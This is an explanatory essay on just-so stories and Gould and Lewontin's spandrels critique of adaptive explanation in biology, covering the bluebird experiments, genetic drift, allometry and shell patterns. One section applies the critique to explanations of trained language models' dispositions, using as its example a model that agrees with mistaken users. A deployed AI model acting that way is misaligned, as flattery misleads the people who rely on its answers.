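# Just-so stories and the spandrels critique of adaptationist explanation

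## What adaptive explanations and just-so stories are

In biology and the philosophy of science, a just-so story is a plausible account of a trait's origin that people accept without a test it could have failed. The term is a criticism, usually aimed at adaptive explanations, which explain a feature of an organism by how that feature helped the organism's ancestors. In a 1979 paper, the paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin developed this criticism into a general case against their colleagues, and biologists and philosophers have argued over it since.

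### Selection, chance and the traits they leave behind

A trait is any feature of an organism that can be compared with another's, such as leg length, wing-case color, or a male bird's readiness to attack. In natural selection, heritable traits that help their bearers survive and reproduce become more common over generations. In the beetle example from the University of Minnesota's *Mechanisms of Evolution*, birds spot green beetles more easily than brown ones and eat more of them, so the brown beetles leave more young and the genes for brown spread. Genetic drift is random change in gene frequencies in a finite population. If somebody steps on several green beetles, and two brown ones happen to raise four young, the share of brown beetles also rises in the next generation, though their color did not cause the increase. Someone who saw the beetles only afterwards could not tell from color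 alone whether selection or drift had occurred.

An adaptation is a trait that exists because natural selection favored it for what it does. A byproduct, or spandrel, is a trait that arose as a consequence of something else, without selection for the trait itself. Stephanie Keep uses hemoglobin to illustrate both in *Misconception Monday*, published by the National Center for Science Education, an American group that supports the teaching of evolution. Hemoglobin's structure is an adaptation for carrying oxygen, while the redness of blood is a byproduct of hemoglobin's chemistry and has no function.

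A constraint is a limit that ancestry, development or structure puts on the forms a trait can take. A giraffe, despite its long neck, has the same number of neck vertebrae as a mouse. Current utility is what a trait is useful for now, which may differ from why it arose. For example, whale hip bones, left over from ancestors that walked, now anchor some abdominal muscles.

### What an adaptive hypothesis claims

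An adaptive hypothesis is a claim about the past, namely that natural selection favored a particular trait for a particular function. Calling hemoglobin an adaptation for carrying oxygen implies that the molecule once came in heritable variants, that animals whose variant carried oxygen better left more descendants, and that they did so because of the oxygen rather than some other effect of the same genes. Any of these claims could be false even if hemoglobin carries oxygen well in living animals.

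This is why a trait's present usefulness does not establish the claim. In *Foxes in the Show*, the biologist Richard Dawkins retells the example of a fox that runs repeatedly along its own tracks in the snow. Its paws flatten the snow, which makes each trip easier than the last. The fox benefits, but paws inevitably flatten snow, so there is no need to suppose that selection shaped them to do it. A trait's function can also change. Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Sex and Death*, give the example of the small bones in the mammalian ear, which are converted jaw bones. They are now useful for hearing, but that cannot be why they first appeared.

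A trait can also be an adaptation even if it is harmful now. The human taste for sweetness may have led our ancestors to ripe, nourishing fruit, but it now leads many people to candy. If that history is right, the taste is an adaptation despite any harm it does today.

The fox and candy examples both come from George C. Williams, an American evolutionary biologist who thought adaptation was so important that it deserved its own branch of biology. He also thought his colleagues were careless with the concept. In *The Scientific Study of Adaptation*, the ninth chapter of his 1966 book *Adaptation and Natural Selection*, he argued that a beneficial effect is not by itself evidence of adaptation. An investigator should treat an effect as the result of physical law, or as an accidental consequence of some unrelated adaptation, unless there is clear evidence of a mechanism designed to produce it.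 Under this rule, a biologist may say that the purpose of a turtle's trip up the beach is to lay eggs, but not that the purpose of a lemming's plunge into the water is suicide.

Williams's model case of clear evidence of adaptation was the eye, in a description he borrowed from the theologian William Paley: transparent lenses, a dark membrane behind them at exactly the distance where an image forms, and a large nerve running from the membrane to the brain. Chance does not produce such an arrangement. But not every part of the eye is well designed. Williams counted the inverted human retina among the body's errors of organization, understandable only as a product of its history.

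He admitted that his standard relied on intuition. Biologists had no agreed procedure for determining a trait's function, and the obvious answer could mislead them. For example, skin makes more pigment when exposed to sunlight, but the obvious explanation for this had proved at best partly correct when investigated. So by 1966, a leading advocate of adaptive explanation had already conceded much of what its critics would later say.

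### How a book title became a charge

Rudyard Kipling published his *Just So Stories for Little Children* in 1902. According to Oxford University Press' *How the stories got their name* (2015), they began as bedtime stories for his daughter Josephine, who insisted that he tell them "just so", without changing a word. In one, a crocodile stretches a young elephant's short nose in a tug-of-war, and elephants have had trunks ever since.

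Writers on evolution soon began using the title as an insult. Glenn Branch, in NCSE's *Just-So Stories*, traces this use to long before Gould, whom many people credit with starting it. In 1918 the science writer Lancelot Hogben compared the elephant's trunk with Jean-Baptiste Lamarck's theory that organisms pass on changes they acquire during life. In 1935 the anthropologist Earnest Hooton complained that anatomists had made the tarsier, a small primate with large eyes, the hero of a "scientific Just So story". Gould himself wrote of a "just-so story" tradition in natural history in 1977. A 1978 *New Scientist* piece on sociobiology fixed the phrase in its present sense.

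Most readers got the name "sociobiology" from a large book that the Harvard biologist E. O. Wilson published in 1975. He defined the field as the "systematic study of the biological basis of all social behavior". Twenty-five of the book's twenty-seven chapters dealt largely with animals and caused little controversy. The first and last chapters, which covered humans, set off a bitter dispute, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sociobiology*, mainly because readers understood Wilson to be arguing that many troubling kinds of social behavior could not be changed.

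Gould and Lewontin were among the sixteen people who signed a letter against the book in the *New York Review of Books* that November. Much of the letter, *Against "Sociobiology"*, was political. Allen, Beckwith and colleagues (1975) placed Wilson in a line of thinkers whose theories had served to justify existing privilege, and they referred to sterilization laws and the gas chambers of Nazi Germany. They also objected to his method. They complained that he wrote of genes for conformity and for spite with no evidence that such genes existed. When a behavior suited his account, he called it adaptive. When one did not, as with social unrest, he called it maladaptive and attributed it to a failure to evolve fast enough, so no behavior could count against the account.

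Wilson (1975), in *For Sociobiology*, replied a month later that the signers had read a political message into his work. He quoted his own published warning against concluding that whatever is, should be. This was a strong answer to the political objection, since he had written explicitly that a genetic bias could not justify a practice. He did not address the objection about method, beyond inviting readers to check the letter's quotations against his book.

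Gould's 1978 article, "Sociobiology: The Art of Storytelling", pressed that objection. One of his examples was David Barash's study of mountain bluebirds, in which males attacked other males near the nest more fiercely before the eggs were laid than after. Barash's explanation was that fighting has drawbacks and benefits a male only while he can still lose the chance to father the brood. Gould allowed that this was plausible and might well be true. He objected that Barash had asserted it without further testing, solely because it was consistent with natural selection, and had then drawn lessons about human adultery. Gould wrote that "virtuosity in invention" had replaced testability (quoted in Costello, Sedlacek and colleagues, 2026, *Evolutionary Psychology Hypotheses Are Testable and Falsifiable*). On this reading, an account becomes a just-so story through the way people treat it, and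 Barash's explanation would have been an ordinary hypothesis if he had offered it as a conjecture to be tested.

The 1979 paper extended the complaint from sociobiology to evolutionary biology as a whole, where the underlying dispute was already old. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* traces elements of it to the nineteenth century. Its modern form goes back at least to two founders of population genetics. In 1930, Ronald Fisher treated natural selection as the only important influence on how traits evolve, while Sewall Wright, from 1931, also gave weight to other causes.

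### Hypotheses, predictions and Popper's swans

Gould's complaint relies on a standard from the philosopher Karl Popper. A hypothesis is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. Popper's example was the statement that all swans are white. No number of white swans can prove it, because the next one may be black, but a single black swan refutes it. Black swans exist, so the statement is false, but it is still falsifiable. The claim that swans have whatever color suits them best is not falsifiable unless someone specifies which colors would suit a swan and which would not, because a swan of any color would fit it.

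A hypothesis is a proposed cause, and a prediction is a statement of what observers should find in definite circumstances if the hypothesis is right. Costello and his co-authors, who write in defense of evolutionary psychology (the study of the human mind as a product of natural selection), think that much confusion comes from mixing up the two. Their example is Lamarck's theory. One version of the hypothesis is that species change because organisms pass on traits they acquire in life. If an experimenter alters a trait in some animals and their young do not have it, a defender can save this hypothesis by answering that only changes arising from within the organism count. The same result would contradict the more specific hypothesis that organisms pass on changes the environment makes in them.

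Costello and colleagues draw two checks from this. The first is whether anyone could feasibly observe the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. The second is whether the hypothesis could still be true if the prediction failed. If it could, that test cannot falsify the hypothesis.

An adaptive hypothesis about the jewel wasp meets this standard. The female lays her eggs in the pupa of a blowfly and controls the sex of each one. If she is the first to reach the pupa, about 91 percent of her eggs are daughters. If another female has already laid eggs there, she lays far more sons than daughters. The hypothesis is that selection favored females who adjusted the sex ratio of their eggs to the mates available to their sons. A lone female needs only a few sons because they will mate with their sisters, but a later female's sons can also mate with the first female's many daughters.

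So far this is a story like the bluebird one. In 1980, however, John Werren calculated what proportion of sons a latecomer should lay for each brood size. He predicted nearly all sons in a small brood and a larger share of daughters as the brood grows. The wasps could have proved him wrong by laying the same mixture every time, but their broods fitted his figures quite well, though not perfectly. Philosophers still disagree about how much such a fit establishes, and in particular whether it shows that selection was the most important cause of the behavior or only one of the causes.

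### The same question about trained models

A large language model is a program that produces text, and its behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the actual continuation more probable. In fine-tuning, developers continue this process on a smaller set of examples of the behavior they want. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a person or a program gives each one a score called a reward, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, which let them compare the model before and after a given stage.

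A disposition is a model's stable tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances, such as agreeing with users who are mistaken. Developers do not write most dispositions in by hand. A training explanation is an account of which data, rewards or other features of training produced a disposition, and it helps developers who want to remove the disposition or know where else it will appear. If a model agrees with mistaken users, one might guess that the people who scored its answers liked agreement, or that its pretraining text was full of polite conversation. Both guesses sound reasonable, as the story about the bluebirds did. Do training explanations face the charge that Gould and Lewontin brought against adaptive ones, and what tests could answer it?

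## Gould and Lewontin's case against adaptive storytelling

In 1978 the Royal Society of London held a symposium on adaptation. Nearly everyone on the program favored adaptationism, the practice of explaining traits primarily by natural selection. The organizers asked Lewontin, who had voiced doubts about it since Wilson's *Sociobiology* came out, to speak last and argue the other side. In *The Pattern of Life's History* (1995), Gould recalled that Lewontin disliked flying and Gould wanted a trip to England, so they agreed on a joint paper that Gould would deliver. Gould wrote nearly all of it. He had developed similar doubts independently, by working on random models of how lineages branch, where he learned how much apparent pattern chance can produce, and by reading German and French biologists who explained the forms of animals more by structure than by adaptation.

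Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, began with a building.

### The spaces under the dome

The central dome of St. Mark's Cathedral in Venice rests on four round arches. Where two neighboring arches meet at a right angle, they leave a tapering triangular space below the dome. Gould and Lewontin called these four spaces spandrels, a word that later critics disputed. Mosaic artists filled each one with a design that fits it closely. An evangelist sits in the broad upper part, and beneath him a man representing one of the biblical rivers pours water into the narrowing corner. The dome is round, but the artists divided its circles of angels, disciples and virtues into quadrants that line up with the spandrels.

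Setting a round dome on four arches creates triangular spaces between the arches, with or without mosaics, and the artists made good use of these spaces. The whole design is so harmonious that a visitor might suppose the architect arranged the arches to make room for the evangelists. The close fit shows how carefully the artists worked, but it doesn't explain why the spaces exist.

The ceiling of King's College Chapel in Cambridge illustrates the same point. Its fan vaults leave a row of open spaces along the midline, which the builders decorated with alternating Tudor roses and portcullises. It would be absurd to claim that the spaces exist to hold these decorations. Dr. Pangloss, the philosopher in Voltaire's novel *Candide*, reasons this way when he concludes that noses were made to carry spectacles because everything exists for the best purpose. Gould and Lewontin took the word "Panglossian"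 in their title from him.

Their next example, Aztec human sacrifice, was closer to biology. In 1977 the anthropologist Michael Harner proposed that the Aztecs practiced it because they were chronically short of meat, and Wilson used the idea to illustrate an inherited human appetite for meat. Gould and Lewontin suspected that Harner had reversed cause and effect. Following another anthropologist, Marshall Sahlins, they saw sacrifice as one part of a large religious and political system that also upheld social ranks and tribute between cities. People were killed for religious and political reasons, and some Aztecs then ate parts of the bodies. The details fit this reading better. Many experts doubted that the Aztecs lacked protein. Only people of high status ate the meat, and they ate only the limbs, which would be unexpected if the purpose were to relieve a general shortage.

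Gould and Lewontin chose examples from outside biology because readers have no habit of explaining ceilings by natural selection, so they see the inversion at once. They then asked whether biologists would have seen it so easily in an animal. The examples cannot show that living things are full of spandrels, because we know how a cathedral was built, while biologists are usually still trying to learn the equivalent about an organism.

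### Dividing the organism into traits

Gould and Lewontin used the name "adaptationist programme" for a way of working that they traced to the nineteenth-century biologists Alfred Russel Wallace and August Weismann. A biologist who follows it divides an organism into traits and explains each one as the best possible design for some function. When a trait turns out to be less than ideal, as often happens, the biologist argues that improving it would have made other traits worse, so the organism as a whole is the best available compromise.

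Dividing an organism into traits can prejudge whether each one is an adaptation. Gould and Lewontin used the human chin as an example. People have chins and other apes do not, and one could easily invent uses for the chin. But it sits where two regions of the growing jaw meet, an upper one that holds the teeth and a lower one that forms the body of the jawbone. If the upper region shrank faster than the lower one over human evolution, a point of bone would end up jutting out at the bottom without any selection for the point itself.

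Treating the chin as a unit also affects how a biologist interprets its evolutionary history. It tends to lead to the view that the chin is a new stage that humans added to the end of their ancestors' growth. Looking at the two growing regions leads to the opposite view, which most specialists favored by 1979, that adult humans keep the proportions of their ancestors' young. Asking what the chin is for may therefore be a mistake, however carefully an investigator tests the answer.

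Gould and Lewontin objected that biologists seldom considered any explanation for an imperfect part other than a trade-off. The adaptationist programme attributed well-designed parts to selection, and badly designed ones too, on the grounds that selection must have been improving something else. They compared this reasoning with Pangloss's defense of his syphilis. Pangloss explains that if Columbus's expedition had not caught the disease in the West Indies, Europe would have had neither chocolate nor cochineal, a red dye.

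Gould and Lewontin expected colleagues to protest that their description of adaptationism was a caricature, since every evolutionary biologist accepts that chance and other causes play some part. They answered that scientists usually dismiss a rival explanation by accepting it in principle and then confining it to circumstances so narrow that it can never matter. Biologists held, for example, that genetic drift was important only in populations so small that they would probably die out before they affected the course of evolution. A biologist could sincerely say that not everything is adaptive and still never consider another kind of explanation when studying a particular animal.

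### How a failed story survives

To show the habit at work, Gould and Lewontin listed four styles of argument.

When an adaptive explanation fails, the simplest response is to replace it with another. In some clams, and in the similar-looking animals called brachiopods, the two halves of the shell meet along a zigzag line. Biologists once thought that the zigzag strengthened the shell, but later explained it as a sieve that keeps out particles above a certain size. Similarly, they first explained horns, antlers and tusks as weapons against predators, then as signals in contests between males. Gould and Lewontin said that the newer explanations might all be right, but asked why biologists always responded to a failed explanation by looking for another purpose and never considered whether the part had one.

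Sometimes the investigator has no replacement explanation and assumes that one must exist. Costa and Bisol studied genetic polymorphism, the presence of several versions of the same gene in one population, in deep-sea animals. They hoped to find that it varied with the stability of the environment. When it did not, they concluded in 1978 that animals from different major groups must have different adaptive strategies. This is the most telling of the four examples because a definite prediction failed in a professional study and the researchers kept the belief behind it. Their new conclusion was also weaker than their original hypothesis, since they did not say what the strategies were.

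In 1899 Wallace argued that every detail of color and form in land snails must be adaptive, even where different-looking snails seem to live in the same surroundings. He suggested that the surroundings might differ slightly in their plants and insects, or in their exposure to sun and wind at critical times of year. People would not notice such differences, but they might matter greatly to a snail. This is possible, but the same explanation could be given for any snail as long as nobody identifies the difference and measures it.

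The last style is to explain a part by its present or supposed use and ignore everything else about its form. Gould and Lewontin's example was the text beside a full-size fiberglass *Tyrannosaurus* at Boston's Museum of Science. The text suggested that the animal's tiny front legs, which could not reach its mouth, might have helped it get up from lying down. Gould and Lewontin accepted that the animal used its front legs for something. But *Tyrannosaurus* descended from dinosaurs with longer, ordinary front legs, and a use for short ones does not explain why they shrank. They thought the legs had probably shrunk as a side effect of growth, as the head and hind legs became relatively larger, and that biologists could test this with standard methods for studying how body proportions change with size.

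A museum label and a passage from 1899 are weak evidence about how professional biologists worked in the 1970s. Gould and Lewontin anticipated this objection to the label and replied that similar arguments appeared regularly in the professional literature, but their main evidence for that was a study of two pairs of birds.

### Why no result counted against the programme

Gould and Lewontin also argued that none of these styles of argument allowed an adaptive explanation to be rejected for lack of evidence. They wrote that they would have objected much less to the programme if such rejection had been possible. They might still have disliked trying adaptation first, but biologists could at least have turned to other kinds of explanation when it failed. They gave two reasons why adaptive explanations were not rejected in this way.

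One of Gould and Lewontin's objections was that biologists who gave up an adaptive story usually replaced it with another, and the supply of such stories is limited only by imagination. For example, the claim that the zigzag in some shells strengthens them failed, but no single failure of this kind could refute the more general claim that the zigzag is for something.

The other reason was that biologists set too low a standard for accepting a story. They often asked only whether it was consistent with natural selection, and stopped there if it was. But an inventive person can find a plausible story for almost any trait, even one whose actual history was quite different. Gould and Lewontin thought the hard part of any historical science was finding criteria to identify the true account among the many plausible ones.

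The bluebird studies had both faults, which need different remedies. A biologist who is too quick to replace one story with another could test each one well and still never ask whether the trait is a byproduct. Accepting stories too readily means running no tests, so the biologist might miss the right adaptive explanation as easily as a non-adaptive one.

### The bluebirds

The study was David Barash's 1976 work on mountain bluebirds, which Gould had already criticized in 1978. Barash studied two pairs. While the male was away foraging, he placed a stuffed male bluebird near the nest, then counted the returning male's aggressive approaches to the model and to his own mate. He did this three times at each nest, at ten-day intervals, once before the female laid her eggs and twice afterwards.

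At the first showing, the males were very aggressive toward the model and less so, but still substantially, toward their mates at both nests. Over the next two showings, attacks on the model declined steadily and attacks on the mates fell almost to zero.

Barash argued that fighting benefits a male only while a rival could still father the brood, but he also had to explain the attacks on the females. He reasoned that if a female has probably mated with the stranger and other females are available, a male might leave more descendants by getting rid of her and finding another mate. Barash concluded that his results were consistent with an evolutionary interpretation.

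Gould and Lewontin agreed that Barash's results were consistent with his adaptive explanation, but pointed out that they were just as consistent with habituation, the fading of a response to a repeated stimulus. At the second showing, the male might test the stuffed bird he attacked ten days earlier, recognize it as a fake and leave his mate alone. The males' experience of the model increased as the nests advanced from one stage to the next, so nobody could tell which of the two had calmed them down.

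A simple control would have distinguished the two explanations. Barash could have shown the model to males that had never seen it, after their mates had laid eggs. If his explanation was right, these males should have paid it little attention. If the earlier males had merely grown used to the model, the new ones should have attacked it as fiercely as the others did at first. Barash had dismissed habituation without testing it. His figures also came from only two nests, so they would have needed support in any case.

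In 1978 Morton and colleagues repeated the experiment in a closely related species, the eastern bluebird, with some variations, including a stuffed female alongside the stuffed male. They wrote that they had hoped to confirm that Barash's conclusion held for bluebirds generally, but they could not. At no stage of nesting did a male approach his mate aggressively after testing the model. Females often approached the male model, and they attacked the female model more than the males attacked the male one. By the third showing, one female had torn off the stuffed female's head and flown away with it.

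Barash's account of how males treat their mates therefore failed at every stage in a neighboring species, the eastern bluebird. Habituation could not explain the failure at the first stage. Eastern males do face a risk of adultery. In a later DNA study described in the University of Georgia's UGA Research Magazine, 19 percent of bluebird chicks were not related to the male paired with their mother. That risk alone, then, does not make a male bluebird attack his mate. These results do not show that Barash was wrong about mountain bluebirds. The repeat also could not show whether his own males had simply got used to the model, because it used different birds, which never attacked their mates.

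Morton and colleagues reconciled their result with Barash's explanation by suggesting that replacement females might be plentiful among mountain bluebirds and scarce among eastern ones. A mountain male could then drive off a mate he suspected and find another, while an eastern male would do better to keep his. On this account, both attacking the female and not attacking her were adaptive. They concluded that both studies were consistent with evolutionary theory, as they presumed any careful study would be.

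That last remark may have been a joke, but Gould and Lewontin took it seriously and asked what use there was in a theory "that cannot fail in careful study". By "theory" they meant the application of natural selection to particular cases. They were not questioning whether species evolve.

Their reply did not mention that Morton and colleagues' suggestion about replacement females could have been tested. Someone could have counted the unmated females in both species, and if the eastern birds had as many as the mountain birds, the suggestion would have been wrong. But Morton and colleagues, like Barash, gave no sign of thinking the matter needed checking before they called the results adaptive.

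### What the charge covers

Gould and Lewontin were criticizing a procedure they believed to be common among evolutionary biologists, in which a researcher proposes an adaptive story for a trait, treats the story's plausibility as evidence for it, and simply proposes another story if the first one fails. They were not objecting to every claim that a trait is an adaptation. Some of their sentences sound like the claim that adaptive explanations are unfalsifiable by nature, but in the bluebird case they called the test of Barash's explanation "obvious", so they thought at least some of these explanations could be tested.

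Near the end of the paper, Gould and Lewontin recount a visit by the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer to the laboratory of Francis Galton, who studied fingerprints. Spencer had his prints taken, and Galton told him that nobody had yet discovered how the patterns arise, and that anatomists had been dissecting the fingers of unborn children to find out. Spencer said that this was the wrong way to begin, and that one should ask what purpose the ridges had to serve and work backwards. He said they obviously protected the delicate mouths of the sweat glands between them, and he built a long and ingenious theory on this basis. Galton answered that the arguments were beautiful and deserved to be true, but that the glands open along the tops of the ridges, not between them. Gould and Lewontin used the story to contrast reasoning from purpose with the study of growth. It also shows that an adaptive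 hypothesis can include a definite claim about anatomy, which in this case a single observation refuted.

Gould and Lewontin's evidence is weakest on how common the habit was. They offered perhaps a dozen cases, chosen because they illustrated the fault. Three of these (Barash, Costa and Bisol, and Morton's team) came from professional research published within the previous four years, so the habit certainly existed. But they did not sample papers on adaptation and count how many had tested a rival explanation, so nobody could say whether Barash was typical or unusually careless. Even so, people who rejected their wider conclusions could accept some of the complaint. Sober, in *Sociobiology and the Extension of Evolutionary Theory*, thought that a research program does not succeed or fail with any one of its models, but agreed that some popular versions of sociobiology had drawn grand conclusions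 from very slender evidence. Others replied more sharply, including Queller (1995) in *The Spaniels of St. Marx and the Panglossian Paradox*, which is subtitled as a critique of a "rhetorical programme".

Gould and Lewontin, like Darwin, regarded natural selection as the most important mechanism of evolution. They quoted Darwin's complaint, in the last edition of *On the Origin of Species*, that critics kept accusing him of explaining everything by selection, although he had said since the first edition that it was "the main, but not the exclusive means" of change. They presented their own list of other causes, which included drift and side effects of growth, as a return to his position. Gould later made the concession more strongly, saying that hands and feet work very well and that he knew of no way to build well-adapted structures except by natural selection. He granted that looking for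 an adaptive purpose first often works, but objected that it also fails in many cases because many structures exist for other reasons.

Gould and Lewontin also made a claim about nature, separate from their complaint about method. They thought that the basic body plans of animals are so tightly integrated that they can change in only a few ways, and that these constraints often explain more about an animal's form than the selection driving the change. Strict testing could still show that most adaptive stories were true, but Gould and Lewontin expected otherwise. Some European biologists held that an unknown internal force builds the body plans, a view Gould and Lewontin rejected as close to mysticism. They accepted that selection may drive change, but thought that ancestry and growth determine which changes are available to it.

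## Explanations of traits that do not appeal to selection for them

Gould and Lewontin also listed five kinds of explanation that biologists could use instead of an adaptive story, and they called the list incomplete. Some of these explanations do not involve natural selection. Others involve it heavily, but a biologist who asks what selection favored the trait for will still get a wrong or incomplete answer.

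### Chance

The simplest alternative is genetic drift, in which chance changes how common a variant is. For example, brown beetles could become more common because someone happened to step on a few beetles of other colors. Drift is strongest when a few migrants found a new population, because the population starts with only the variants they happen to carry. Two populations can come to differ through drift even if neither one's variant is better than the other's.

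Drift can also override selection. Suppose a gene copy with a new mutation leaves on average 1 + s copies in the next generation, while an ordinary copy leaves 1. Gould and Lewontin put the chance that such a mutation ever spreads through the whole population at only 2s. For an advantage of 1 percent (s = 0.01), that chance is 2 percent, so about 98 of every 100 such mutations disappear.

The chance is low because a mutation starts as a single copy. Suppose the number of copies it leaves in the next generation averages 1.01 and follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for such random counts. It then leaves none about 36 percent of the time, compared with about 37 percent for a mutation with no advantage, so the advantage barely helps at first. To derive the figure of 2s, let p be the chance that the line from one copy survives indefinitely. The line dies out only if every copy in the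 next generation also starts a line that dies out, which gives 1 − p = e^(−(1 + s)p). For small s, the solution is close to p = 2s.

People who tell adaptive stories often assume that the right mutation will eventually occur and spread, but this may take a very long time if the mutation's advantage is small. With an advantage of a twentieth of a percent, only one in 1,000 such mutations will spread.

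A harmful variant can also become fixed, meaning that every member of the population carries it. This is rare when the population size, N, multiplied by s is large, and common when Ns is about 1 or less. By the standard formula, if two variants start out equally common, the worse one becomes fixed with probability 1/(1 + e^(2Ns)). With s = 0.01, that is about 12 percent in a population of 100 (Ns = 1) and about two in a billion in a population of 1,000 (Ns = 10).

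Populations of 100 are unusual, but drift can also matter in much larger ones. Traits such as shape and behavior often depend on many genes, so selection on the whole trait may be strong while its effect on each gene is very weak. Ns for a single gene can therefore be near 1 even in a large population. Gould and Lewontin concluded that many of these genes may be fixed for variants that are not the best available. The formulas show that this can happen, but to show that it happened to a particular trait, a biologist would need estimates of past population size and selection, or genetic evidence.

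### Parts that change together

Selection on one part of an animal often changes another. One reason is pleiotropy, in which a single gene affects several traits. A second is allometry, the regular change in an animal's proportions with its size. Parts may also compete for the same material as they grow, or alter each other's shape by pressing together.

Gould and Lewontin used brain size as a measurable example. Biologists plot the logarithm of brain size against the logarithm of body size, and the slope of the line shows how brain size changes with body size. At a slope of 1, an animal twice as heavy has a brain twice as heavy. Comparing species within each major group of vertebrates gives a slope of about 0.66, so a species twice as heavy has a brain about 58 percent heavier. Gould and Lewontin thought this pattern was so widespread that it must result from selection for good design, although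 nobody knew what made the design good. Among adults of a single warm-blooded species, the slope is usually between 0.2 and 0.4. Many biologists, including Gould in 1974, had proposed adaptive reasons for this lower slope too.

The geneticist Russell Lande examined breeding experiments on mice that Douglas Falconer had published in 1973. Selection on body size alone had also changed brain size, at a slope of 0.35 across the generations, which fell within the range that others had explained adaptively. Such a slope can therefore arise without selection for particular brain proportions, though that selection may still have acted in some wild species.

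Rats gave a similar but less consistent result. In the experiment reported in *The effect of selection on brain and body size association in rats* (Atchley, 1984), researchers bred two lines of rats for faster weight gain between three and nine weeks of age, two for slower gain, and two at random as controls, for 23 generations. They measured brain size by filling the empty skulls with alfalfa seeds and weighing the seeds. The fast-gaining rats ended up with brains about two and a half standard deviations larger than those of the controls, and the slope across all the lines was about 0.44. The slow-gaining rats, however, had clearly smaller brains than one control line but not the other. The two control lines had diverged in brain size, which Atchley attributed to drift.

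Selection can change such proportions when it acts on them directly. *Individual Cryptic Scaling Relationships and the Evolution of Animal Form* cites an experiment on guppies in which brain size for a given body size diverged by 9 percent in two generations. An adaptationist could therefore answer that selection may maintain the usual proportions, even if it was not needed to produce them.

A byproduct can also be useful. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* describes a mathematical model of human evolution in which selection acts directly on the number of mature ovarian follicles, and the brain expands as a side effect. In the model, larger brains benefit early human species and slightly harm later ones. The model shows only that such a history is possible.

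The same reasoning applies to the body form of some mites, flies and beetles that feed on fungi. The females reproduce while they are still larvae. Their offspring eat them from the inside, emerge from the hollow shell, and are eaten by their own offspring a few days later. Gould and Lewontin thought it foolish to look for an advantage in the juvenile form itself. The fungus is plentiful but soon gone, so selection favored females that bred quickly, and females that breed early enough still have the body of a larva.

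Their favorite example, the human chin, was later tested more directly. In *Is the human chin a spandrel?*, von Cramon-Taubadel, Scott and colleagues (2026) compared three explanations for the chin: drift, direct selection, and side effects of selection on other traits. They measured 532 skulls and their matching jaws from 15 groups of living apes, including humans, and used the family tree to estimate the measurements of common ancestors. Since the human line split from the chimpanzee line, the skull and jaw as a whole had changed more than drift would predict.

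Von Cramon-Taubadel and colleagues then estimated which way selection had pushed each measurement and compared that with the way it had actually moved. They counted a match as direct selection. If a measurement had moved against the push, they inferred that it had followed changes in other parts. If selection had favored a chin directly, nine measurements at the front of the jaw should each have changed in a particular direction, but only three showed significant direct selection. They concluded that the chin was largely a byproduct of selection for smaller front teeth and of changes in the skull that came with upright walking. However, the nine measurements describe features that all apes share and leave out the projecting point that only humans have, so they are better evidence about the front of the jaw as a whole than about the point.

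### Selection without better design, and good design without selection

Gould and Lewontin sometimes used "adaptation" more broadly to mean any good fit between an organism and its surroundings. They argued that selection and good fit can each occur without the other.

Lewontin imagined a mutation that doubles the number of eggs an animal lays. Its carriers have more young than their neighbors, so the mutation spreads quickly. But if the animals use their food no more efficiently than before, the same number survive to adulthood. A predator might even start hunting the species because its young are abundant, leaving it rarer than before, even though selection favored the higher egg count throughout.

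The higher egg count is still an adaptation in the stricter sense, because selection favored it for producing more young. The example refutes the assumption that whatever selection favors must make a species more efficient or more numerous, but it is not an objection to adaptive hypotheses in general.

The shapes of sponges and corals often suit the currents around them without having been selected for. In many cases, the current itself produces the shape as the animal grows. Biologists can be sure of this when genetically identical members of one colony grow into different shapes in different spots, because there are no genetic differences between them for selection to act on.

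Climate can affect a trait directly, so biologists can be wrong to take a trait's variation with climate as a sign of genetic adaptation. Some aquatic insects, for example, grow into smaller adults with fewer eggs when the water is warmer or colder than is best for them. Their body size would vary with climate even if every population had the same genes.

The same distinction applies to people. Someone who moves to the mountains adjusts to the thin air within a lifetime but does not pass the adjustment on, though the capacity for it is presumably inherited. Resistance to malaria in carriers of the sickle-cell gene is inherited, and it spread through selection. People also pass on useful practices through learning. Gould and Lewontin thought that much of the confusion in human sociobiology came from treating these learned practices as if selection on genes had produced them.

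### Different routes to the same result

Even if selection explains why a trait exists, it may not explain the particular form the trait takes. Cerion, a West Indian land snail, almost always has a white, thick and rather squat shell where it lives on rocky, windy coasts. Gould and Lewontin accepted ordinary adaptive reasons for all three features. But there are at least two ways for the mottled young shell to turn white, two ways for it to thicken, and three patterns of growth that make it squat. All 12 combinations occur in the Bahamas.

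Snails on eastern Long Island in the Bahamas develop white, thick, squat shells through one combination of developmental pathways, and those on Acklins Island through another. Gould and Lewontin thought that asking which combination was the better design would probably lead nowhere, because each population had its combination for historical reasons and another would have served well enough. They did not show that the 12 combinations found in the Bahamas work equally well. A biologist who found that snails with one of them survived storms better would have reason to reopen the question.

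### Structures that find a use later

The last kind of explanation covers structures that exist because of how a body grows or what its ancestors were like, and that later become useful, as the spaces under the dome of St. Mark's did for the mosaic artists. Gould and Lewontin's main biological example came from the German paleontologist Adolf Seilacher. Many clams and other mollusks, as well as brachiopods, have patterns of diverging lines or chevrons on their shells, which appear as colors, ribs, grooves, and structures within the shell's minerals. Unlike ordinary growth lines, these patterns do not follow the growing edge of the shell.

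Seilacher did not know how the pattern forms. A likely source is the mantle, the soft tissue that lays down the shell. If growth varies around regularly spaced points in the mantle, the effects can overlap and produce diverging lines. Simple computer simulations of this process reproduce the pattern. Such an explanation covers both ribs and colors, whereas biologists who looked for the advantage of each separately had not noticed that they were versions of the same pattern.

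Seilacher judged that most examples of the pattern have no function. Some of the colored clams live buried in sediment, and others have an outer covering so thick that the colors do not show. In some species the pattern appears only in odd or diseased individuals, or as a rare accident of growth. A useful pattern should also be fairly uniform, because selection should remove the versions that work badly. Seilacher found that the pattern varied far more where it had no apparent use than where an engineer would expect it to work.

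Colors that no animal can see cannot be signals, but they could still have other uses. The comparison of variability is stronger evidence because Seilacher could also apply it to the few cases where the pattern does have a function. One is *Pteria zebra*, a mollusk that lives on the branches of small colonial animals related to jellyfish. Its colored chevrons match its surroundings and vary little.

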